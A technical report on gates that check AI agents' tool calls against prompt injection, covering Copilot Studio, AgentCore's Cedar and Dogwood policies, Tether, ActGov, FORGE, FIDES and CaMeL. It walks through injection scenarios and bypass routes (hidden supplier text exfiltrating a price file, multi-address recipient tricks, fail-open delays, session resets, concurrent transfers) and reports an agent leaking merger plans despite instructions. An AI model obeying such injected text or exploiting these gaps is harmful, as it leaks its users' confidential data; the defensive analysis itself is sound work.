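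The administrator guide is less clear. It describes a "Set error behavior" setting that covers both late answers and errors. The default lets the agent continue, and the alternative is "Block the query". But a note further down the page says the tool will run if no decision arrives within one second, without mentioning the setting.

The note and the developer guide most likely describe the default. Pangea, a security provider whose service uses the interface, calls the two options fail-open and fail-closed and says that under fail-closed the agent stops and notifies the user. Parts of the administrator guide may be out of date, because it is marked as prerelease documentation although a Microsoft notice reposted by itelio gave 10 December 2025 as the date of general availability. An administrator who chooses to block on errors should test that setting, for example by connecting a trial agent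 to a service that waits two seconds before it replies.

Failing open by default means that a fault in the security service doesn't interrupt anyone's work. But employees would have trouble noticing that the protection had gone, since approved actions also proceed without any visible sign. Administrators could check for missing answers in Microsoft's audit logs of exchanges with the service. An attacker might also exploit the default by slowing the service down. Each request can include the outputs of earlier tools, which may contain the attacker's own text, so a very long document could in principle delay the analysis.

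Some designers accept the interruptions. The gateway in *Mandato* fails closed, and the one in *Bounded Agents* blocks an action even when the only fault is that it can't reach its decision log. In Copilot Studio, the setting applies to an environment (a container for a set of agents) or a group of environments. An organisation could therefore fail closed for agents that can email outsiders and fail open in a separate environment for agents that only answer questions from public material.

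### Agents and tools outside the check

Copilot Studio applies its check only to agents that use generative orchestration, in which a model plans the steps. Older "classic" agents don't get the check, so an organisation that also uses them needs another control for them.

Defender also has gaps. Scalzi (2026) points out in *Security Monitoring of AI Agents in Microsoft Defender XDR* that it doesn't monitor Microsoft 365 Copilot, the target of EchoLeak. Microsoft runs that assistant itself and records its activity in a separate audit system. Defender does cover agents that an organisation manages through Agent 365, Microsoft's control system for agents. For these agents, Microsoft states that Defender inspects the user's prompts, the tool calls and the tools' responses, and can block an action before it happens. But Trent explains in *Runtime Protection for Agents* that this check sits at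 the tool gateway and applies to tools registered with Agent 365, so it doesn't cover unregistered tools.

According to Trent, the default rule for these agents records suspicious activity but lets the action finish, and an administrator has to add a custom rule to block it. Scalzi recommends adding a blocking rule for all agents straight away. For agents that run on employees' own computers, Microsoft advises starting in a similar audit mode to see how accurate the detections are. That is a sensible way to avoid disrupting work, but audit mode only records theft, so the organisation has to move on to blocking to prevent it.

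Alerts depend on another setting, the Microsoft 365 connector. According to Microsoft's *Protect your environment in real-time during agent runtime*, if the connector is off, Defender still blocks suspicious actions in Copilot Studio, but the alerts no longer appear in the Defender portal. The security team might then not learn that someone had attacked an agent.

The check also sends confidential data to a new recipient, the security service. This data includes the user's messages and earlier tool outputs, which may contain the contents of internal files. Microsoft warns that an outside provider may have different rules for handling data and may process or store it in another region. An organisation has to vet the provider as carefully as it vets any other company that receives its files.

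### When the enforcement layer itself is at fault

A gate can sit in the right place and still fail because of a bug. Taneja and Weber found nine defects in their own software. One defect let through commands that matched none of the gate's patterns. They fixed it by assigning all such commands to a general category, so that none could pass unclassified.

A similar fault in Microsoft 365 Copilot affected paying customers. Organisations can label emails as confidential and set a data loss prevention policy to stop Copilot Chat from processing them. In early 2026 Copilot summarised some of those emails anyway. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) quotes Microsoft's 3 February advisory, in which the company blamed a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up labelled items from the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Other folders appeared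 unaffected. Customers had first reported the problem on 21 January.

Microsoft confirmed the bug and began rolling out a fix in February, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot*. TahawulTech reported that the notice also appeared on a support site for the English health service, which said no patient information had been exposed. Microsoft said nobody gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see, according to Ada Derana's *Microsoft error sees confidential emails exposed to AI tool Copilot*.

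That is more reassuring about snooping colleagues than about prompt injection. The employee may read her own sent mail, but the policy was supposed to keep the labelled messages away from the model. Once they are in the prompt, an attacker can instruct the model to pass them on, as in EchoLeak. The labels and the policy were correct, but the software that applied them missed two folders. The policy failed without anyone tricking the model, so a more resistant model would not have helped.

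Even when everything works as designed, labels can also have less effect than their names suggest. CX Today's *Microsoft Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails, Risking CX Data Security* quotes Microsoft documentation for a label setting that excludes content from Copilot in certain Office apps but leaves it available to Copilot in Teams and in Copilot Chat. An administrator who tested the label only in Word might wrongly conclude that it worked everywhere. A better test would put a harmless labelled message in every mail folder and ask about it from each application that includes Copilot, then repeat this after updates.

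## How do written rules approve or block an action?

A gate can decide whether to let a tool call through by comparing it with rules that the organisation has written in a formal language. AWS's AgentCore gateway does this with a feature called Policy. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), Policy left its trial phase on 3 March 2026. Policy keeps the rules outside the agent's code, so a security or compliance team can change them without the agent's developers.

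The main attraction of written rules is consistency. AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, calculated that an agent that makes a mistake in 0.1 percent of its steps has only about a 35 percent chance of completing 1,000 steps without one (Mzekandaba, 2026, *AWS creates gateway to 'trust' AI agents*). The exact figure is nearer 37 percent. A written rule doesn't make the agent more accurate, but it applies in the same way to every step. Garman gave the figure while introducing Greenlight, a newer service that uses automated reasoning to block tool calls that break a company's policies (Pogorelec, 2026, *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*).

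### How Cedar reaches a verdict

AgentCore's rules are written in Cedar, an open-source language that AWS developed for deciding who may do what. According to AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, each rule either permits or forbids an action. Its scope names a principal (the user the agent is acting for), an action (the tool) and a resource (in AgentCore, the gateway in front of the tool). A rule can also have conditions, introduced by "when" or "unless", about the user or the inputs in the tool call.

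For each call, the policy engine finds the rules that match and then decides as follows:

1. If any forbid rule matches, it blocks the call.
2. If no forbid rule matches and at least one permit rule does, it allows the call.
3. If no rule matches, it blocks the call.

The first step lets a company set a limit that no other rule can override. The last step is default deny, which blocks any tool that no rule covers. An "unless" clause on a forbid rule makes an exception to that rule only, so the call still needs a permit rule to go ahead.

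In Cedar, AWS's policy language, the order of the rules makes no difference. Many firewalls apply the first rule that matches, so an administrator can let through traffic that should be blocked just by moving a line. In one Cedar example, one rule permits refunds under $500 and another forbids refunds on orders more than 90 days old. The engine blocks a $200 refund on a 100-day-old order whichever rule comes first. Cedar also has no loops, so the engine always finishes its evaluation, usually fast enough that the user doesn't notice.

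### Three emails under one policy

The example policy below is written in simplified Cedar for the invented company whose supplier hid instructions in a document. The company's employees have addresses ending in @company.example, and it has approved one outside partner, orders@partner.example.

```
// Rule 1: whom staff may email through the assistant
permit (
  principal is User,
  action == Action::"send_email",
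  resource == Gateway::"office"
)
when {
  principal.hasTag("employment") &&
  principal.getTag("employment") == "staff" &&
  (context.input.recipient like "*@company.example" ||
   context.input.recipient == "orders@partner.example")
};

// Rule 2: no attachments to outsiders
forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"send_email",
  resource == Gateway::"office"
)
when { !context.input.attachments.isEmpty() }
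unless { context.input.recipient like "*@company.example" };
```

In the first call, the assistant emails the summary to the employee's colleague, lena@company.example. Rule 1 matches because the employee is on the staff and the recipient's address has the required ending. Rule 2 doesn't match because the email has no attachment, and the rule exempts colleagues anyway. The gate allows the call.

In the second call, the assistant asks the approved partner for a delivery date, again without an attachment. Rule 1 matches the partner's exact address and Rule 2 doesn't match, so the gate allows this call too. If the model attached the price file, both rules would match and the gate would block the email, because a forbid rule overrides a permit rule.

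In the third call, the model follows the hidden text and tries to send the price file to an unknown outside address. Rule 1 doesn't match and Rule 2 does, so the gate blocks the call. If the prices were in the body of the email instead of the attachment, neither rule would match, and the gate would still block the call by default.

### Facts the model cannot change

The policy gets the employment tag from the employee's login session, in a signed token that the model can't alter. It gets the recipient and the attachments from the tool call, which the model wrote.

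Even when the model is fooled, a rule can rely on an email's recipient, because the mail tool sends to the address that the gate checked. Inputs that only describe the action, such as a confidentiality rating that the model filled in, are not reliable. AWS points out that Cedar rules allow only certain values for the inputs that the model gives a tool, but this protects the company only if those values determine what the tool does.

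Whoever writes a rule therefore has to know how the tool handles its inputs. In Rule 1, the asterisk stands for any text. If the mail tool accepts several comma-separated addresses in the recipient field, an attacker could have the model write "thief@outside.example, lena@company.example", which passes the rule because it ends with a company address. A separate field for blind copies would leave a similar gap, since neither rule covers one. The tool should accept one recipient per call, or give the gate the addresses as separate items in a list so that it can check each one.

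### The same address with different text

The illustrative policy has a more basic weakness, which is that it does not check the body of an email. Suppose the supplier who hid the text is also the approved partner. The model could then paste the company's prices into an email to orders@partner.example. The gate would allow it because it has the same user, tool and recipient as the harmless question about delivery, and neither email has an attachment.

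AgentCore can also check text. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* includes a rule for a bank's agent that rejects any dispute filing whose description contains a US Social Security number. The rule calls a separate detection service and blocks the filing if the service's confidence is at least 0.2. Like any scan for secrets, the rule would probably miss a list of prices, which has no standard format. To separate the two emails reliably, the gate would need a record of where the text came from or a second model to read it.

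The company could remove the partner from Rule 1, but then the assistant couldn't ask about deliveries either.

### Hiding tools from the model

The gate can sometimes block a tool before the model proposes an action. An agent normally begins by requesting a list of available tools from the gateway. AWS explains that AgentCore then uses partial evaluation, which means running the policy with the user and the tool specified but not yet the inputs. If no possible inputs could lead to approval, the engine leaves the tool off the list.

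In the illustration, a contractor has no "staff" tag, so Rule 1 can't match, whatever address the model enters. The gateway would therefore hide send_email from the contractor's assistant. It would still offer the tool to an employee's assistant because some recipients are acceptable.

Hiding a tool from the model has the practical benefit that the model makes fewer plans the gateway would reject. AWS argues that the model can't try to call a tool it hasn't been shown, but this is slightly too strong, since hidden text in a document could supply the tool's name. The gateway would still block the resulting call.

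### Rules that depend on earlier actions

Cedar evaluates each request on its own and gives identical requests the same answer, whatever the agent did in between. This makes decisions easy to audit, but it prevents Cedar from enforcing many ordinary business limits, such as requiring an assistant to get approval before it acts or to stay under a daily spending limit. A Cedar rule can cap a single transfer at $1,000, but the agent could make 50 such transfers without breaking that rule.

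In August 2026, AWS released Dogwood, an open-source extension of Cedar whose rules can refer to earlier actions. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) explains that Dogwood searches the record of past events and adds the result to the current request as a field, and that Cedar then evaluates the request as usual. Every valid Cedar rule is also a valid Dogwood rule. In AgentCore, rules that use history are called temporal policies.

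The gateway records up to three events for each tool call. A request event means that the policy authorised the call, a response event means that the tool finished successfully, and an error event means that the policy blocked the call or the tool failed. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* uses an agent that moves money to show what rules over these events can do:

| Purpose of the rule | What the engine looks for | Result in the example |
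|---|---|---|
| Pay only accounts the agent has looked up | A lookup in the last hour that returned the same account | Blocks a transfer to any other account |
| Use each approval once | An approval in the last hour with no completed transfer since | Blocks a second transfer until there is a new approval |
| Limit the number of calls | More than three transfer requests in five minutes | Blocks the fourth transfer |
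| Limit the total | Transfer requests that add up to 3,000 or more in five minutes | Blocks the third transfer of 1,000 |

The first pattern would suit the Copilot Studio example, in which the customer's address came from a lookup and the attacker's blind copy didn't. A temporal rule can also deal with the prices in the partner's email. In this illustration, again simplified, the assistant can't email outsiders for 24 hours after it opens a confidential file:

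```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"send_email",
  resource == Gateway::"office"
)
when temporal {
  formerly within 24h Action::"open_file"::response{
    eventResource: resource,
    input.folder: "confidential"
  }
}
unless { context.input.recipient like "*@company.example" };
```

If the hidden text makes the model open the price file, the gate will block the email to the partner even if the model rewords or encodes the prices, because the rule doesn't depend on what the email says. It will also block the harmless question about delivery if the employee asks the assistant to send it later in the same session. This rule would be too restrictive for a company that often needs to open the price file and email the partner in one session.

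Timing can also defeat a temporal rule. InfoQ repeats an example from AWS in which an agent has a limit of $5,000 and starts three transfers of $2,000 at once. If the rule adds up responses, the gate allows all three, because no transfer has finished. Changing one word in the rule, so that it adds up requests instead, makes the gate block the third. AWS's one-time approval rule appears to have the same weakness. It checks for completed transfers, so two transfers sent together could both use the same approval.

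AWS's documents are also inconsistent about whether request events include denied calls. The post on writing Dogwood rules says that a limit on refund requests counts refunds that the gate denied. The developer guide says that request events are for authorised calls and that the gateway records denied calls as errors. An administrator who depends on such a limit should test it with a few calls that the gate is certain to block.

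The history covers only one session, and the calling application chooses the session identifier. A caller can therefore reset a count by starting a new session, and AWS warns that such a limit is "not a security control against a determined caller". The application should set the identifier in code that the model can't influence. Even then, a per-session limit does little against an attacker who sends the same email to a thousand employees, because each employee's assistant has its own count. AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* reports that AWS announced separate rate limiting for the gateway at the same time.

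According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, a policy engine can hold up to 25 temporal rules, each with up to three history conditions, and no condition can look back more than 24 hours. If the engine has any temporal rules, requests without a session identifier fail, which is the safer default. When an administrator adds or changes a temporal rule, open sessions end and users have to start again.

Dogwood also lacks one of Cedar's main strengths, automated analysis. InfoQ reports that Cedar's analysis tools don't work on temporal conditions, which is why AWS created a separate language. Anyone who runs Dogwood outside AgentCore needs an event log with reliable timestamps and authenticated entries. AWS says its first interpreter is for testing the language, not for production. It has since introduced a Dogwood Local Engine.

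### Tether and data that moves between files

The illustrative temporal rule has another gap because it recognises confidential data only by its folder. The model could copy the prices into an ordinary file, wait for a new session and send the copy. A rule could also check for the copying step, but the attacker could add another step.

Researchers at Google and two universities built a policy engine that follows the data an agent handles. In *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026), an agent working at a computer's command line has access to a sensitive inventory. It uploads a harmless status report to an outside site, then copies the inventory over the report and runs the same upload command again. A rule that examined only the command would have to allow both uploads or block both.

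Tether keeps a label for each file. At the start, the inventory is "Sensitive" and the report is "Public". The policy allows uploads of public files only, so it allows the first upload. It also allows the copy, but the copy changes the report's label to "Sensitive", so Tether blocks the second upload. The label follows the data through any number of copies, so the policy doesn't have to list every route.

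A command's effects can be hidden in a script, so Tether runs each command in a temporary copy of the file system, records which files it reads and writes, and holds back its network requests. If the policy permits everything the command did, Tether makes the changes real. Otherwise it discards them. Tether can't always tell which data a program used, so if a script reads one file and then writes another, the second file gets the first one's label even if the two are unrelated.

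The engine is written in Lean, so the researchers could prove some of its properties by machine. For example, the order of the rules can't change a verdict, and a blocked action leaves the recorded labels unchanged. An organisation can also prove that its policy meets a requirement of its own, such as no network access after reading a sensitive file.

The researchers tested one Tether policy on recordings of 344 harmful and 1,590 harmless coding-agent runs from two benchmarks. Among the runs whose actions it could fully trace, Tether blocked every attack. It also stopped 2.3 percent of the harmless runs in one benchmark and 5.0 percent in the other. The perfect score excludes attacks that break no data-flow rule and actions that involve systems Tether can't trace, such as databases. Tether can block all contact with those systems, but it can't follow individual pieces of data through them.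 An office assistant's mail and shared files are usually in online services with the same problem, so its gate would need labels from those services.

### Who writes the rules, and how software finds mistakes

Most compliance officers don't write Cedar, but many already have written procedures for human staff, which AgentCore can translate into rules. AWS describes a process in which a language model drafts the Cedar policy and ordinary software checks it for errors. The software first generates a schema, a list of the agent's tools and their inputs, from the tools' descriptions. If the draft refers to a tool or input that isn't in the schema, it fails the check and the model tries again.

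A draft that passes goes to Cedar Analysis, which turns each rule into a mathematical formula and checks it against every possible request. The check can find rules that never apply, such as one that requires a customer to be both Gold and Platinum. It can also find rules that always apply, such as one in an AWS example that gives a discount if the order is for at least 100 items or for fewer than 100.

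Conflicts between rules are harder for a person to spot. AWS gives an example with these two:

- Permit a refund if the customer is Gold and the amount is under $100.
- Forbid a refund if the customer is Gold or Platinum and the amount is under $500.

The software looks for a request that the first rule permits and the second doesn't forbid. The first rule permits refunds only to Gold customers and only under $100. The second forbids any refund under $500 to a Gold customer. No refund can satisfy both, so the permit rule can never take effect. Gold customers can't get larger refunds either, because no rule permits them. The analysis proves that the rules conflict, but a person has to decide which one is wrong. Perhaps whoever wrote the second rule meant to forbid refunds over $500.

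When an administrator attaches a set of rules to a gateway, AgentCore repeats the analysis on the whole set and rejects the set if it finds an error. The analysis can also compare an old policy with a new one. In AWS's example, a policy excludes limited-edition products from a discount, and someone narrows the exclusion to limited-edition orders of more than 200 items. An order for 73 limited-edition items now qualifies, so the discount is easier to get even though the added condition looks stricter. The software reports that the new policy is "more permissive". NVIDIA is adopting Cedar for OpenShell, its system for confining agents, partly because Cedar policies can be compared (Raman, 2026, *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell*).

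All of these checks concern the logic of the rules, so they can't show that a rule matches what the organisation wanted. In AWS's introduction to Cedar, for example, the requirement is that refunds be "limited to $500 or less", but the rule permits amounts below 500. The gate would therefore block a refund of exactly $500, which the requirement allows. The analysis wouldn't flag this rule, because it is valid, uses real inputs and has no conflicts.

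Plain-language rules can also leave out necessary details. AWS gives the example "No more than three transfers per hour", which could mean three by one caller or three from one account. It recommends stating the time window, the exact threshold and whether failed attempts count. Some instructions can't become rules, and the translation tool sets those aside. An instruction to act in the customer's best interest doesn't describe a specific action. An instruction to remove a Social Security number before saving a note would require the gate to edit the call, but the policy engine can only allow or block it. Dogwood can't forbid weekend wire transfers either, because it can't refer to days of the week.

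The tool returns each rule next to the sentence it came from so that a person can compare them. AWS states that validation "doesn't confirm that the policy says what its author meant". A sensible precaution is to write sample calls with the correct verdicts before anyone sees the generated rules, including boundary cases such as a refund of exactly $500. An administrator can also run a new temporal rule in log-only mode, which records the verdict without enforcing it.

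### A hospital policy that blocked almost every change

In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) show how valid rules can still be hard to use. They built their own translator from plain language to Cedar. A model wrote the rules from the agent's instructions, its tool descriptions and a policy document. Cedar's software checked the syntax and logic, and a second model judged whether the rules kept the original meaning. The first model then revised its draft in response to both.

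Mondl and colleagues tested the translator on a policy of 88 rules for agents that work with electronic medical records. Another team had written the policy, mostly with a language model, and turned 23 of its rules into code by hand. To compare the two approaches, Mondl and colleagues added further restrictions from that team's software. They then ran recordings of earlier agents through the resulting Cedar policy.

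The Cedar policy blocked many more recordings than the other team's 23 hand-coded rules had flagged as unsafe. For example, when agents worked on ordinary tasks through a standard set of tools, the rules found violations in 23.0 percent of recordings, while the Cedar policy blocked 57.7 percent. The study presents this as evidence that the Cedar policy has better coverage.

That may be right, but across three set-ups, the policy blocked 253 of the 259 recordings of ordinary tasks in which the agent tried to change a record. Two of the rules it applied most often required the agent to restate the patient's identity and get confirmation before making a change. The recorded agents may have broken those rules, perhaps because the test gave them nobody to ask. Even so, if a hospital switched on the policy with the same agents, the agents could hardly change any records.

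The study measured how much of the written policy the rules covered, but didn't test whether agents could still finish their work, though it warns that overly narrow rules can lead developers to turn the protection off.

### Policies written for each task

A policy for a single task can be much narrower than a company-wide policy, which has to permit everything that any employee may need. When the employee asks for a summary of the supplier's document and an email to Lena, the assistant needs to open one document and write to one person. A policy with only those two permissions would block access to the price file. It would also block an email to the approved partner, which the company-wide policy allows.

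Writing a new policy by hand for each request would take too long, so researchers have tried having a model do it. In Conseca, a system introduced in *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025), a model writes a policy from the user's request and trusted background information, and ordinary software enforces it. Progent, another system from 2025, also restricts which tools an agent can call and with what inputs. Zhang, Peng and colleagues explain in *ActGov* (2026) that when a Progent policy changes, a mathematical solver checks whether the new version allows more than the old one. A company could use this check to accept tighter rules automatically and send looser ones to a person.

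The model that writes the policy may be as easy to fool as the model the policy restricts. If it reads the supplier's document first, the hidden text could trick it into allowing the assistant to send the price file. If it writes the policy without reading the document, it may not know what the task requires. This doesn't matter for the email to Lena, but if the employee says "do what the supplier asks in his latest email", the policy will be either too broad or too narrow.

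Zhang and colleagues tried to reduce this danger by having a model write the rules in advance. Their system, ActGov, translates each tool call into a short record with a fixed set of possible values. One entry might show whether the tool sends data outside, and another whether an input came from an untrusted source. Because the number of possible records is finite, a solver can check all of them for one that the rules would allow but a safety requirement forbids. If it finds one, the model revises the rules. The rules stay fixed once administrators approve them.

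When ActGov runs, software applies the rules, but a language model still fills in some entries in the record, including the source of an input. An attacker might therefore try to mislead that model into making a false entry. The solver can't detect a false entry because it checks the rules and assumes the records are correct.

The researchers tested ActGov on two collections of office-style tasks with planted attacks. In AgentDojo, the steps are fairly predictable. In AgentDyn, the agent often has to follow legitimate instructions that it finds along the way. These are the results with DeepSeek-v4-pro, the strongest of the four models in the test at completing tasks without a defence:

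| Test and defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, no defence | 87.8% | 83.9% | 6.1% |
| AgentDojo, Progent | 81.6% | 79.9% | 0.8% |
| AgentDojo, ActGov | 75.5% | 71.3% | 0.0% |
| AgentDyn, no defence | 76.7% | 72.9% | 8.6% |
| AgentDyn, Progent | 21.7% | 24.3% | 1.4% |
| AgentDyn, ActGov | 60.0% | 51.1% | 0.7% |

Both systems stopped most of the attacks, though even without a defence, no model had let more than 11.1 percent succeed. Progent let the agent finish more work than ActGov on the predictable tasks and far less on the others. ActGov had an advantage because its rules came from a training set drawn from the same benchmark. When the researchers used the AgentDojo rules on AgentDyn, no attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 10.0 percent of its tasks when it was not under attack. A company that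 added new tools or took on a new kind of work could expect similar trouble until it updated its rules.

The main results also depended on ten rounds of revision with human review. In a separate test on AgentDyn, the researchers removed the reviewers, allowed five rounds and used less training data. The same agent then completed 53.3 percent of its tasks with rules written by DeepSeek-v4-pro, but only 31.7 and 28.3 percent with rules from the two weaker models. The attack success rate was below 1 percent with all three sets of rules, so a company that measured only blocked attacks would have missed the difference.

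## How can a gate tell a legitimate message from a hijacked one?

The invented company's gate still has to distinguish between two emails to the approved partner. One is the employee's harmless question about a delivery date, and the other is a hijacked message containing the company's prices. Rules about the user, tool and recipient treat both emails the same way. The emails differ in their history, because the hijacked one draws on a confidential file that the model opened after reading an outsider's text.

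A gate can act on this difference if ordinary software records the provenance of each proposed action, meaning the earlier inputs that may have influenced it. Tether does this for files on one computer. Provenance is harder to track in a conversation, because the model processes all the text together and nobody can be certain which parts influenced its next proposed action.

### Labels and how they spread

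Provenance systems usually attach two labels to data when a tool reads it. The integrity label records whether the data is trusted or could have been written by outsiders. The confidentiality label specifies who may read it, either as a level such as "public" or "secret" or as a list of people. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives exact rules for combining labels. Anything derived from several inputs is untrusted if any of them is untrusted, and only people allowed to read every input may read the result. In symbols, inputs with integrity labels I₁ and I₂ and lists of permitted readers R₁ and R₂ produce a result labelled (I₁ ⊔ I₂, R₁ ∩ R₂), where ⊔ gives "untrusted" if either side is untrusted.

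Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example with no attacker. Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered emails. One, from Priya, previews the quarterly sales. Another is from Marco, who isn't yet allowed to know the figures. Once the agent has read both, the permitted readers of anything it writes are {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so it can't reply to Marco without a check. If Priya had copied Marco in, the permitted readers would be {Alex, Marco} and the agent could send the reply.

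Costa and colleagues build two basic policies on these labels. The first allows a consequential action, such as sending an email, only if nothing untrusted influenced it. The second allows data to go only to people listed as its permitted readers. Used alone, the first policy lets an employee deliberately send confidential data to an outsider but prevents hidden text from causing the same disclosure. The second limits what an injection can leak but doesn't stop the injection itself.

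The delivery question passes both policies because it comes only from the employee's request, which counts as trusted and public. The email with the prices fails both because the supplier's document influenced it and the partner isn't a permitted reader of the price file. The gate applies both policies without examining the wording of either email.

### One email traced through FORGE

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, describe FORGE, a gate that stores an agent's history as a graph and checks it with rules in Datalog, a database query language. Their main example closely resembles the invented case. A user asks an agent to summarise a vendor's document, which contains an instruction to send internal data to an outside address. FORGE records seven events:

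- v0: a system message sets up the agent
- v1: the user asks for the summary
- v2: the agent calls the tool that reads the vendor's document
- v3: the file system returns the document, including the hidden instruction
- v4: the agent calls the same tool on a sensitive internal file
- v5: the file system returns that file
- v6: the agent proposes an email to an outside recipient

Each tool result depends on the call that produced it, so v3 depends on v2 and v5 depends on v4. Each call depends on everything the model had received when it wrote the call. The first file request, v2, therefore depends on v0 and v1, and the second, v4, also depends on the vendor's document. The email, v6, depends on all the earlier events, including both files.

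The policy needs five rules. The symbol ":-" means "if", and a comma means "and":

```
Tainted(x)   :- UntrustedInput(x).
Tainted(x)   :- DependsOn(x, y), Tainted(y).
HasSecret(x) :- SensitiveInput(x).
HasSecret(x) :- DependsOn(x, y), HasSecret(y).
Deny(x)      :- ExternalSend(x), Tainted(x), HasSecret(x).
```

The second and fourth rules refer to themselves, so a label can pass along a chain of any length. When the agent proposes v6, FORGE has five relevant facts: v6 sends data outside, v3 is untrusted, v5 is sensitive, and v6 depends on both v3 and v5. The engine then derives the verdict:

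1. v3 is untrusted input, so v3 is tainted.
2. v6 depends on v3, so v6 is tainted.
3. v5 is sensitive input, so v5 has a secret.
4. v6 depends on v5, so v6 has a secret.
5. v6 is an external send, is tainted and has a secret, so the gate denies it.

A denial overrides any permission, as in Cedar. FORGE blocks the email before the mail tool runs and returns the reason to the agent. It does not block v4, the request for the sensitive file, even though that call is already tainted, because the last rule covers only external sends.

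The same rules give these verdicts for an email to the invented company's partner:

| What the model has already read | Tainted | Has secret | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither file | No | No | Not denied |
| The supplier's document | Yes | No | Not denied |
| The price file | No | Yes | Not denied |
| Both files | Yes | Yes | Denied |

The assistant can therefore send the partner a price when an employee asks it to, provided the model hasn't read anything from outside. A company that never wants prices sent outside would need another rule. Like the temporal rule for AgentCore, this policy blocks the harmless question about delivery once the model has read both files. FORGE records what may have influenced the model but can't determine what actually did.

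### What FORGE's guarantee assumes

FORGE guarantees that an action the policy denies will never run, but only under certain conditions. One is complete mediation, which fails if, for example, the agent's code opens its own raw network connection. The facts must also be accurate. An unnecessary dependency in the graph may block a safe action, and a missing one can hide an attack. If nobody had marked the vendor's document as untrusted, the derivation would have failed at its first step.

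The policy also has to match what the organisation intended. Like AgentCore, FORGE can use a language model to draft rules from plain language, and Palumbo and colleagues require someone to validate the draft before use.

In a small test, a GPT-4.1-mini agent sent top-secret merger plans to the attacker in all five trials, even though its prompt told it not to leak data. With FORGE, the agent ran five trials under each of three policy set-ups, and it never sent the plans and always completed the harmless task. FORGE's denials follow from its rules rather than from the model's behaviour, about which five trials would be weak evidence. More trials would therefore mainly test whether the gate intercepts every action and records it correctly.

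### FIDES and the tainted conversation

In the basic design that Costa and colleagues analyse, an assistant that reads outside mail all day would often be unable to take consequential actions. The whole conversation has one label, the strictest label of any message in it. Once the assistant opens one outsider's email, every later tool call counts as untrusted, so the policy blocks all consequential actions for the rest of the conversation, even those unrelated to the email.

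Their own system, FIDES, keeps the outsider's text out of the conversation. When a tool returns data that would worsen the conversation's label, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass that name to another tool, and the software fills in the contents just before the call. If the employee asks the assistant to forward her latest three emails to a colleague, the model can do it without reading them.

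To produce a summary, the main model also has to ask a second model, which has no tools, to summarise the variable's contents. FIDES stores the answer in a new variable. In the invented case, the assistant would open the supplier's document, have the second model summarise it, and send the resulting variable to Lena. The hidden text reaches only the second model, which can't open the price file or send email. The hidden text could still spoil the summary, for instance by making it empty.

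Some tasks require the main model to learn something from the text. Costa and colleagues give the example of checking three emails for a meeting request and adding any meeting to the calendar. FIDES can restrict the second model to answering yes or no, then show that answer to the main model. If the answer is yes, another query extracts the date and participants into a variable, which goes to the calendar tool without the main model reading it. A policy may reasonably accept a yes-or-no answer derived from untrusted text, since the answer cannot contain an instruction. An attacker could still cause the wrong answer and put an unwanted meeting in the calendar.

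A planner restricted to small answers can still learn a lot by asking many questions. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) tested FIDES with agents that operate a computer through its screen. Hiding every result left the planner with no information about what was on the screen, so the paper let it read yes-or-no answers. It also had to limit the number of calls, because a planner that kept asking could eventually extract everything.

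Microsoft has added FIDES, originally a research system, to Agent Framework, its toolkit for developers. According to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), the feature is experimental and hides untrusted results by default. However, results from an unlabeled tool count as trusted and public, which is the opposite of default deny. Microsoft has asked developers whether to change this. Under the current default, a team that adds a mail connector without labeling it would get no protection from hostile mail.

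### How CaMeL fixes the plan in advance

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, has the model write its whole plan before any outside text arrives. It builds on the two-model design that Willison proposed in 2023 and repairs a flaw in it. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) illustrates the flaw with a request to send Bob a document, where Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The model with the tools never reads the notes, but the other model does, and text hidden in them could make it return the attacker's address. The assistant would then follow the correct steps but send the document to the attacker.

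CaMeL handles a request as follows:

1. A planning model receives only the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. When the program needs information from outside text, it calls a quarantined model, which has no tools and returns an answer in a fixed format, such as an email address.
3. A special interpreter runs the program and records, for each value, where it came from and who may read it.
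4. Before each tool call, the interpreter gives a policy the tool's name, its inputs and their records, and the policy allows or denies the call.

In another of Willison's examples, the program gets the user's last email, has the quarantined model find Bob's address in it and sends him a reminder about a meeting. The address came from an email, so the interpreter treats it as untrusted. The policy allows the reminder only if the user already trusts the address. Otherwise, the system can ask the user. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which models such agents mathematically, reproduces this behaviour. Injected text can't change the subject or body, which the planner wrote, but the address is still labelled untrusted when it reaches the email tool.

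For the supplier's document, the program would have steps to open it, summarise it and email Lena. Hidden text can't add a step that opens the price file, because the planner finished the program before the document was opened.

Labels that only follow data can miss a leak when a program chooses between steps. Suppose a program emails the partner "yes" if a confidential note mentions a price rise and "no" if it doesn't. Neither word came from the note, but the partner learns whether it mentions a price rise. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) uses computer-checked proofs to show that such labels are not enough for every plan. It also shows that a blocked call can leak information if an attacker can see its inputs. Showing only the name of the refused tool is harmless, so any error message that an outsider could read should leave out the inputs.

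CaMeL checks its policies one call at a time while the program runs, so a task may do a lot of work before its last step fails. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a check before the program starts. It turns the program into a set of possible states and searches for a path that breaks a rule, such as one against messaging a recipient whose address came from untrusted text. If it finds one, it describes the path to the planner, which tries to write a better program. The check simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe programs.

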